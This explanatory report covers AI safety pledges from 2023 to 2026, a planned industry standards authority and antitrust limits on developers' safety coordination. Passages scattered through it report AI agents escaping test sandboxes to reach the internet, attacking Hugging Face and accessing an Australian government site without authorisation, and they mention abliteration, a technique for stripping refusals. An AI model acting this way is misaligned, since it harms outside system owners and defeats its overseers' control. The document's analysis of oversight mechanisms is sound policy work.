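| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | 6 companies | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Each company's own auditor and board committee |
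| Paris call for AI safety and security, November 2026 | About 10 companies, with governments | Be able to shut models down, even during training | None | A planned public repository of test results |

### The White House commitments of 2023

President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House on 21 July 2023. His administration said in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* that it would develop an executive order and pursue legislation.

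The companies made eight promises. They would test each model before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased models from theft, and make it easier for outsiders to report weaknesses. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish what each model could and could not do, study harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

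The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so companies did not have to test the chatbots they were already selling. The companies set no dates, did not say how much testing was enough, and gave nobody the job of checking. They intended to keep the promises until laws on the same subjects came into force.

xAI, which Elon Musk had announced earlier that month, did not sign. Nvidia, IBM, Cohere and five other companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. No Chinese developer took part.

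### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The seven companies from 2023 signed, along with Cohere, IBM, xAI, Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Technology Innovation Institute, and China's Zhipu AI. Nvidia and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

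Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The company would use the framework to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless safeguards reduce it, and to explain how it would find out whether a model was close to a threshold and what it would do then. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, a stronger promise than any in the other three pledges.

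However, each company sets its own thresholds and could set them so high that no model ever reaches them. Companies could also withhold details if disclosing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.

The governments appointed nobody to judge the frameworks, but the frameworks were public and had a deadline, so anyone could see which companies had published one on time. Researchers have since compared the texts, and some legislatures have made publication mandatory.

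### The White House Accord of 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text.

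The signatories agreed to four layers of controls and audits but set no dates for them. The dates came on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. The table combines the Accord's wording with the White House's statement on that meeting, which CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Layer | What the Accord says the company will do | What the company should do next | By |
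|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack | Announce a process for putting the controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| | | Have minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
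| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the controls and receive reports from the teams and auditors | "Aim" to have the committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Alignment here means whether a model pursues the goals its developer intends. The Accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor.

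In May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that models under test were reaching the internet. The Accord's four layers are meant for such cases. OpenAI's controls should detect such an escape, and its internal team should get the sandbox repaired. An auditor should already have checked whether the detection worked. The board committee would receive reports from all of them, so its directors could ask why the test was still running. Like the Forum's warning channel, though, the layers work only if staff recognise that a discovery is serious. They also do not require anyone to warn a potential victim such as Hugging Face.

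The arrangement resembles the way listed companies check their accounts, with an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. But a financial auditor applies published accounting rules and signs an opinion that shareholders can read, and in the United States a regulator inspects the audit firms. The Accord has no equivalent of these safeguards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator and negotiate what that evaluator will examine, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings.

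The schedule adds to this problem. Companies are to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so the auditors may at first have little to audit against. The auditors might help write the standards. That could improve the standards, but the auditors would then be partly checking their own work.

The White House said the companies had "committed" to minimum standards, but only that they would "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. Those committees are supposed to judge whether a company has kept its word.

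**Nobody can enforce the Accord in court, and the White House has announced no penalty for missing a date.** As of early December 2026, the deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 had not passed, so no company had yet kept or broken the timetable. Outsiders will be able to check some of the companies' compliance, because each company has to announce its process publicly and reporters can ask who its auditor is. They will find it much harder to learn whether the controls work.

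Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House event but did not sign, although both companies had signed the pledges of 2023 and 2024. The leaders of the chip maker AMD and the software company Palantir also attended without signing. Zuckerberg said afterwards that the leaders of "every major American lab" had made the commitment. That was an overstatement, since Amazon and Microsoft also develop large models. No developer based outside the United States signed.

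The government has little to do under the Accord. In June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a move in the other direction, towards what the president called "self-policing". The signatories did accept that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Their report would be due about 1 February 2027, just late enough for them to consider whether the companies had met their dates.

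In the meantime the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, a report on the same White House statement. They also stressed the need for standards for auditing internal safety controls. The Forum has experience with such subjects, but its members and the Accord's signatories differ. Amazon and Microsoft are members but did not sign, while xAI and Nvidia signed but were not among the six members that the Forum's director named in June. Unless xAI and Nvidia join, they will have no vote in the body that coordinates how they carry out their promises.

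### The Paris call of 2026

The Paris call of 9 November 2026 is longer than the Accord and contains promises by governments as well as companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives these signatories:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia.

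The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but includes a tenth company, Sakana AI. It also names four civil society signatories, including LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's organisation. The governments may be missing because the call remained open to new endorsements, but that does not explain why Sakana AI appears on only this list.

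BetaKit reported that the American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google and Meta. Neither list of signatories includes Amazon, Nvidia or xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Accord and the Paris call.

The developers' firmest promises are to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting down the models they control. These mechanisms must also work during training and internal use, which is important because the model that OpenAI mainly blames for the Hugging Face attack was never released. But the companies do not say when they would shut a model down.

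Other promises leave more room for interpretation. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in ways consistent with their existing arrangements. A company that already lets a few evaluators see its models could argue that it doesn't need to change anything. The signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and early warning signs, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. This wording would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone about its discovery in May.

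The signatories also address abliteration, a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can try it. The signatories acknowledge the danger but want to preserve the benefits of releasing weights openly, and they set no rule for when a model is too dangerous to release this way.

In the call's strongest commitment, signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. How much this requires depends on each country's standards. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could oversee models in different ways. Governments also promised confidential channels for employees to report serious risks without retaliation.

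The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties. The public repository of test results is the most promising check, but the signatories set no date for opening it, and each can withhold results it considers sensitive.

The Dumfries House Principles, which followed on 4 December, are a statement of values. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that brings together American and European leaders, published the ten principles at the second of two meetings that King Charles hosted. Under the principles, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans must always control it, according to an Associated Press report on WSOC-TV. They also call for those who develop and deploy AI to share responsibility for foreseeable harms, The National reported. It would be hard to prove whether a company had followed such principles.

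### Did the duties become more specific?

Between 2023 and 2026 the pledges became more specific about who should check a company's safety work. In 2023 the companies promised outside testing without saying who would receive the results or make sure someone acted on them. Under the Accord, an internal team, an auditor and a board committee each have a defined job, and the companies have dates for setting them up.

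There was no similar progress on what a company must achieve. The Seoul commitments of 2024 are still the most demanding, because they require thresholds and specify what a company must do if it cannot stay below them. An auditor under the Accord assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, not whether a model is too dangerous to release. The Paris call covers more subjects than the Accord, including open models and whistleblowers, but in less definite terms.

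The Accord also omits some earlier promises. Its four layers do not cover bias, privacy or the labelling of AI-generated media, all of which were part of the 2023 commitments, and they do not require companies to publish what their models can do. But the newer pledges do not cancel the older ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all four pledges, so critics can still hold them to their 2024 promise not to deploy a model whose risks they cannot control.

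### What a pledge can do that a standing body cannot

Like the US government's consortium, a pledge can bring in companies that have stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum. xAI and Zhipu AI both signed the Seoul commitments, and xAI also signed the Accord. Signing takes a day and costs nothing, and few chief executives want to refuse a president in public. A pledge can also give the public a short text and a deadline, which make it easy to see when a company fails to keep it. The Forum has published no comparable deadline for its members to put a safeguard in place.

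A standing body still has staff after a pledge is announced, and they can revise a threshold when models improve, clarify ambiguous wording and pass on information that companies would not publish. The 2023 commitments had no such staff, and the administration that negotiated them left office 18 months later.

The Accord's signatories may get some of both by turning to the Forum. The Forum could publish a common set of minimum standards before 31 January 2027, so that auditors at all six companies would check for the same things. If each company writes its own standards, a favourable audit could mean something different at each one.

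## The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The White House Accord lets each company write its own minimum standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a new body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to write common standards. The authority was still a plan in early December 2026. It grew out of a more ambitious July proposal by Demis Hassabis, which would have given the US government a supervisory role and eventually kept models that failed its tests off the American market.

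### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis described a body that would test frontier models. It would choose a set of benchmarks and a qualifying score. Any model that reached the score would count as frontier, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer released the weights. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

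A developer with a frontier model would submit it for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with national security tests. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

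Developers would help write the first tests, and a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Hassabis therefore wanted the body to develop its own secret tests over time and update them perhaps every three months. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The timing of the review has two weaknesses. "Up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a company could comply by handing over a model two days before release. A review before release also misses models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's agents finished attacking Hugging Face on 13 July, the day before Hassabis published his essay, and the model that OpenAI mainly blames was never meant for release.

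*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, recommends closing the second gap with multi-year agreements. Developers would commit to providing both funding and access to their models, including internal ones, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

Developers had a commercial reason to want a predictable procedure. In June the Trump administration had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the crackdown on Anthropic was "a bit of a wake-up call" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He hoped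 the new body could open before the end of the year.

Dario Amodei wanted a stronger regulator, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

### The federal version stalls

Many executives welcomed Hassabis's idea. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among its supporters and reports that Sam Altman called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk considered it a good starting point. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would also supervise the AI body.

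Mark Zuckerberg called Trump in the week of 17 August to raise concerns about a national AI regulator, according to a Politico report cited in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Musk also spoke to the president. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that the three men were worried about who would run the body and thought it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Musk's position is hard to reconcile with his public praise a month earlier, though he may have liked the general idea and disliked the version that reached the White House.

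Work on a draft executive order had reportedly stalled by 28 August (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). A week later, Constantin described two industry-run options that the White House was still considering: the FINRA-style body and a voluntary ratings scheme like the one the Motion Picture Association, Hollywood's trade group, runs for films. By mid-September Trump had declined to set up the FINRA-style body.

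The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. Most of this history comes from unnamed sources. If it is accurate, the plan lost federal supervision largely because other technology companies opposed it, though the three companies behind the authority would have accepted it.

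### From Amodei's essay to a working group

On 12 September Amodei called for slower development in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) summarises the essay's three proposals. Outside evaluators would have permanent access to the companies to verify safety measures. The leading developers would agree on common safety standards, for which Amodei wanted a narrow exemption from antitrust law. Democratic and authoritarian governments would coordinate with one another.

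The proposal for permanent access addresses the weakness in Hassabis's 30-day review, which is that an evaluator who arrived a month before a release would have had no reason to be at OpenAI in late May. An evaluator already working there could have learned that models under test were reaching the internet and asked why the test was continuing. However, permanent access would have helped only if OpenAI let the evaluator see its internal tests as well as its products.

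Musk suggested that rival developers test one another's models before release. Rivals have the expertise and a strong incentive to find faults, but they would also have a reason to exaggerate them and would learn a great deal about a competitor's unreleased product.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. On 24 September The Information reported the body's tentative name and its plan to start without government oversight. None of the functions reported so far would place evaluators permanently inside a company.

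The working group had discussed several people for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. 李 names Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser; Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; and the investor David Friedberg. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the federal testing centre. The group had not approached everyone it had discussed.

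The mix of Republicans and Democrats suggests that the planners want a body that could survive a change of government. Some of the technical candidates would have conflicts of interest. Christiano helps govern an organisation tied to one of the companies the authority would assess, and METR might apply to the authority for approval as an auditor. The authority could exclude these candidates from certain decisions, but it has published no rules on this.

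### What the authority would do

The working group has settled on four functions and is still debating a fifth. Nobody has published a draft standard, so the examples below illustrate what the rules might contain.

The authority would support testing by outside evaluators before a model is released. Nguyen and colleagues point out that each company now decides whether to give an evaluator access, and grants it under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. A standard could set the same minimum access for every evaluator, such as four weeks with a version of the model that has no safeguards. Results from different companies would then be easier to compare, and a company could no longer look safer by giving its testers less time.

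The authority would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. The hard part is deciding which incidents count. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had acted outside acceptable bounds. Reporting all of them in detail would make the serious ones hard to find, but a narrow definition could exclude a case like OpenAI's discovery in May.

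The rules would also need to set deadlines for reports and specify who receives them. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes health-insurance statistics. The public learned of this on 23 September from Australia's prime minister. A useful rule would require a developer to tell the owner of an affected system within days. If reports went only to the authority, the owner might learn no more than it does under the Frontier Model Forum's private channel.

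The authority could help developers apply their existing commitments consistently, since they interpret many of them differently. In Seoul they agreed to set thresholds for severe risk, but members of the Forum still have no common baseline for measuring how much help a model gives an attacker. The authority could choose one, for example by requiring every company to compare what a person can do with its model to what a person could do in 2023 with a search engine. Two equally capable models would then be more likely to trigger the same safeguards. This may be the authority's most useful task, because the commitments exist and the disagreements are well known. It may also be among the hardest, since the three companies have been discussing these questions in the Forum for years.

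The authority would set qualifications for independent auditors and certify those that meet them. This could stop a company from hiring a friendly firm with little technical knowledge. But the Accord's signatories are supposed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and the authority may not open until 2027. It might then have to reject an auditor that one of its founders had already chosen. Demand for auditors will probably grow in any case, because Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

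Some members of the working group want the authority to run its own tests in addition to those the federal centre already runs. The group has not decided how the two would divide the work. More testing would be valuable if the centre remains short of money and staff, but a company might prefer to send its models only to the tester it helps to fund.

Nguyen and colleagues would avoid this conflict by giving the work to separate organisations. Under their plan, funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded evaluator to credit-rating agencies, which collect fees from the companies whose debt they rate and lost much public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

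They also warn that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would be an obvious target for spies, and that its test results might show how to build a weapon. FINRA never had to manage this danger. They recommend public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for officials with security clearance. An authority with no link to government would find the classified part difficult to arrange.

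### Meta and the developers of open models

Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to take part in the first round of evaluations, according to 李. The authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough, and the authority would write the benchmarks used to measure that capability. It has not settled who may join.

Zuckerberg's objection about concentrated power has some merit. Whoever sets the benchmarks decides which competitors face the cost and delay of testing. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set them, they could make the threshold just low enough to require testing for a rival. They could also make it too high to cover a dangerous model, though that would benefit them less commercially. Meta's exclusion would be odd on safety grounds, because the Forum accepted the company as a frontier developer in 2024.

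Zuckerberg also argued in September that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Meta's breach of an outside system weakens that argument. He still signed the Accord at the end of the month, agreeing to hire an external auditor. He therefore seems to object more to who would write the rules than to outside checks in general, although he may have accepted the Accord because it lets each company choose its auditor.

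Developers of open models have a further reason to worry. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, so a careful tester would have to judge it mainly by what it can do without them. A closed model with the same abilities could pass because its developer controls access to it. The difference in risk is real, but a safety standard that reflects it could favour the business model of the companies writing the standard. Some people in the industry fear that the authority will create a barrier to entry and leave open developers without a say in the standards. Aidan Gomez of Cohere warned of this when he accused the large American companies of forming a cartel.

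In July, Hassabis proposed putting representatives of open-source developers on the board and told Axios that independent members should hold a majority. The three companies have not said whether they will keep either feature.

### Where the plan stood in December 2026

As of early December 2026, there was no reliable public evidence that the authority had opened. A news aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but no established news outlet is known to have confirmed it. The companies' target of late 2026 or early 2027 had not yet passed.

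On 3 December the White House said that the Accord's signatories would coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. This is weak evidence that the authority was not operating, since writing standards for auditors is one of its planned tasks. But Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the Accord, and their chief executives had opposed the authority's federal predecessor, so the signatories might have chosen the Forum even if the authority had been ready.

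### How it compares with FINRA

FINRA makes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses people who work in the securities industry, monitors the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). The planned authority would also be private, but it would have few of FINRA's powers.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned authority |
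|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers under federal law | Voluntary testing at first, later a condition of release in the US | Undecided; no law requires it |
| Access to information | Can demand records and testimony from members | Models up to 30 days before release | Not announced |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bars | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | None announced |
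| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight | None at the start |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry's | Independent majority | Not announced |
| Money | Member fees | Mostly from industry | Not announced |

FINRA's powers depend on one another. If it suspects that a broker misled customers, it can order the broker's firm to hand over emails and accounts, and can punish a refusal. If it finds a serious violation, it can bar the broker from working for any member firm. Because the law requires most brokerage firms to be members, a bar can end a career. The broker can appeal to the SEC, which also has to approve most of FINRA's rules. This gives the accused some protection from a private body run partly by competitors.

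The planned authority lacks the compulsory membership that makes this system work. If it investigated why OpenAI continued its test in May, OpenAI could refuse to hand over internal messages. The authority could then expel OpenAI, but the company could keep selling ChatGPT. Expulsion would hurt the company much more if large customers, insurers or governments refused to buy from developers that the authority had not approved. The authority might gain influence this way, but it would take time.

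An executive order would probably not have provided the missing powers either. FINRA's authority rests on laws that Congress passed for the securities trade, and those laws do not require AI developers to join any such body. Kahn goes too far in calling the SEC the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, since the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for the futures trade. But neither agency's powers extend to AI models. The government would almost certainly have needed a new law to require companies to pass a test before release, as Hassabis eventually wanted.

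Even with FINRA's legal powers, some critics consider it too lenient. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but applied the label to none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG is not neutral, because its clients include people who sue brokers, but its claim is specific enough to check.

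A public majority on the board does not fully solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' interests change and gradually pull the board away from public priorities. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio of LawZero accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but said it needs a clear path to becoming mandatory. The planned authority has not announced one.

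### What it would add to the Frontier Model Forum

Unlike the Forum, the authority would write rules that an auditor could check, and would decide who is qualified to audit. It would also specify which incidents developers should report, whereas the Forum lets its members decide what to share. If the authority also ran its own tests, it would need far more money than the Forum's $3 million a year.

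Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could have tried to give these tasks to the Forum, which they helped to found. They may have chosen a separate body because Meta has a seat on the Forum's board and Zuckerberg opposed the federal version. A new organisation would also let the three companies appoint independent directors from the start, which the Forum has never done.

According to 李, a sceptic who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by creating another organisation. The authority could answer that criticism by publishing a standard that one of its founders does not yet meet, with a deadline for that company to meet it.

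## What competition law lets developers agree on

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell rival products, so any common rule about when a model is safe to release is also an agreement among competitors. American courts treat many such agreements with suspicion. In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked the US government to relax the law for some safety work. Whether developers need that depends on what they want to agree on. Warning a rival about a jailbreak carries far less legal risk than agreeing to slow down development.

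### The American rule

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court reads this as covering only unreasonable restraints, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", meaning without considering the reasons for them. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, such as two bakeries agreeing to bake fewer loaves.

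Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Two bakeries that jointly develop a better oven would probably win a legal challenge, because their customers may get cheaper bread. They could also agree not to sell the design to a third bakery before it is finished. Courts allow such a restriction, called an ancillary restraint, if it is subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it.

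Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that judges might be more lenient towards AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from them. But a company's lawyers may not want to take the risk, because a private plaintiff who wins collects three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

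Section 1 applies only to agreements. A company that delays a model on its own does not violate it, even if it hopes others will follow.

### Five agreements, in order of risk

**Sharing a vulnerability** is the safest kind of agreement under competition law. A company that fixes a jailbreak after a rival's warning still competes on price, quality and release date. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce competition law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that their statement covered technical details such as threat signatures, not prices, customers or strategic plans. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes the Forum's warning channel as compliant with antitrust law.

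The risk grows if a warning reveals more than the flaw. For example, if a company reports that its unreleased model can hack into banks and adds that it will postpone the release by three months, its rivals learn that they can take three more months too.

Sharing warnings about customers can also raise antitrust concerns. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to discuss the cooperation between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic against model copying. He said his division monitored collaboration in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The companies face less legal risk if they share signs of copying and each decides for itself whom to block, because an agreement to block the same customers could look like a boycott.

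**Adopting a common test** is usually lawful as well, and it can help competition by letting customers compare products. But companies could write the test to hurt a rival. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model code, and they won by four votes. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law applied to the scheme. AI developers would face less legal risk if outsiders helped write their test and any company could take it.

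In October, Fladgate reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's models for weaknesses. It would cover only models already on sale, and neither company would keep the other's data, so the testing should reveal little about either company's plans.

Companies take a much greater legal risk if they promise one another not to release a model that fails the test than if each decides alone. A court could treat the promise as an agreement to limit output. The companies could argue that it is ancillary to joint testing, because a test achieves little if a company can fail it and release the model anyway. A judge might answer that they could publish the results and let each company decide. Eleven states and the District of Columbia want federal guidance to say that a restriction is not ancillary merely because it accompanies a lawful project, according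 to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. A rule that an independent tester applies, and that ends once the developer fixes a specific danger, would be easier to defend than one that lets competitors vote on a release.

**Slowing training together** comes closest to what courts condemn outright, because it could delay every participant's next product, including models that no test has shown to be dangerous. Felstead examines several versions of a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their plan, a developer whose model shows a dangerous capability stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger.

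If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but companies have little assurance that their rivals will pause too. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who orders the pauses, they have a better defence, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. A formal pact among the companies is the riskiest option because, as Felstead points out, the notices, inspections and penalties that make a pause credible would also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement.

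**Excluding a firm that will not join** gives it a strong motive to sue. Courts let groups set entry rules, but are much stricter when the members control something that a competitor needs. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed a suit by the maker of a gas burner that had failed an industry association's tests. The company said gas utilities in the association then refused to supply gas for its burners. An AI equivalent would be an agreement among Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all rent out computing power, to refuse it to any developer without a safety certificate.

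aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an argument that Anthropic's Project Glasswing is exclusionary and could violate the Sherman Act. Its members look for security flaws in critical infrastructure and get exclusive access to an Anthropic model called Mythos Preview. The argument seems weak if Anthropic alone chooses who gets the model, since a company can generally choose its own customers.

### Existing protections and their limits

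Congress has protected some joint technical work since 1984. Under what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a plaintiff who wins can collect only actual damages, not three times as much. Developers could build tests together under the act. But it does not cover most agreements that restrict the partners' other research, as a joint slowdown would.

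In 2004 Congress extended similar treatment to organisations that write voluntary standards, provided they work openly, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. The planned Standards Authority might not qualify if three companies controlled it. Even if it qualified, the law would protect only the authority, not the companies that take part in its work.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for security purposes. The exemption could cover a jailbreak that produces working attack code, but is unlikely to cover a finding that a model gives good advice on growing a virus. The act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November only until the end of January 2026. A developer therefore has to check that a later extension is in force before relying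 on the exemption.

A company can also describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the agreement. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter would reassure a company's board, and a court might find it persuasive, but states and private plaintiffs could still sue.

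The two agencies have had no general guidelines on collaboration among competitors since December 2024, when they withdrew the existing ones. They asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026. They were still revising them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Encouragement from the White House would not protect developers either. In 1940 oil companies told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise petrol prices, and the Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. The companies that signed the White House Accord are therefore still responsible for anything they agree on through the Forum.

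| Agreement | Legal risk | What would reduce it most |
|---|---|---|
| Share a vulnerability | Low | Leaving out business plans; the 2015 act, while in force, for cyber threats |
| Adopt a common test | Low if the process is open | The laws on joint research and standards bodies |
| Refuse to release a model that fails | High | A Justice Department letter on the exact terms |
| Slow training together | Very high | A new law |
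| Exclude a firm that will not join | Very high if the group controls something the firm needs | Admitting any firm on equal terms |

### European law

The European Union prohibits both agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, so its officials do not have to prove a formal agreement, as Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains in discussing pricing software. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases, so an agreement to hold back technology can be illegal even if it does not affect prices. EU law does allow a restrictive agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in the market. Joint testing could fit that exception more easily than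 a joint slowdown, which would deliberately delay technical progress. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in September 2026 that she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down, but the invitation does not exempt them from the rules.

### The waiver dispute of 2026

In his September essay, Amodei proposed coordination that could include limits on how much computing power developers use for training, how they structure training runs and how far they use AI to improve AI. He acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

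FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded on 15 September. He said he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He argued that companies that ask for new regulations are asking for barriers that keep competitors out, and that if they also want an antitrust exemption, "everyone should be deeply suspicious".

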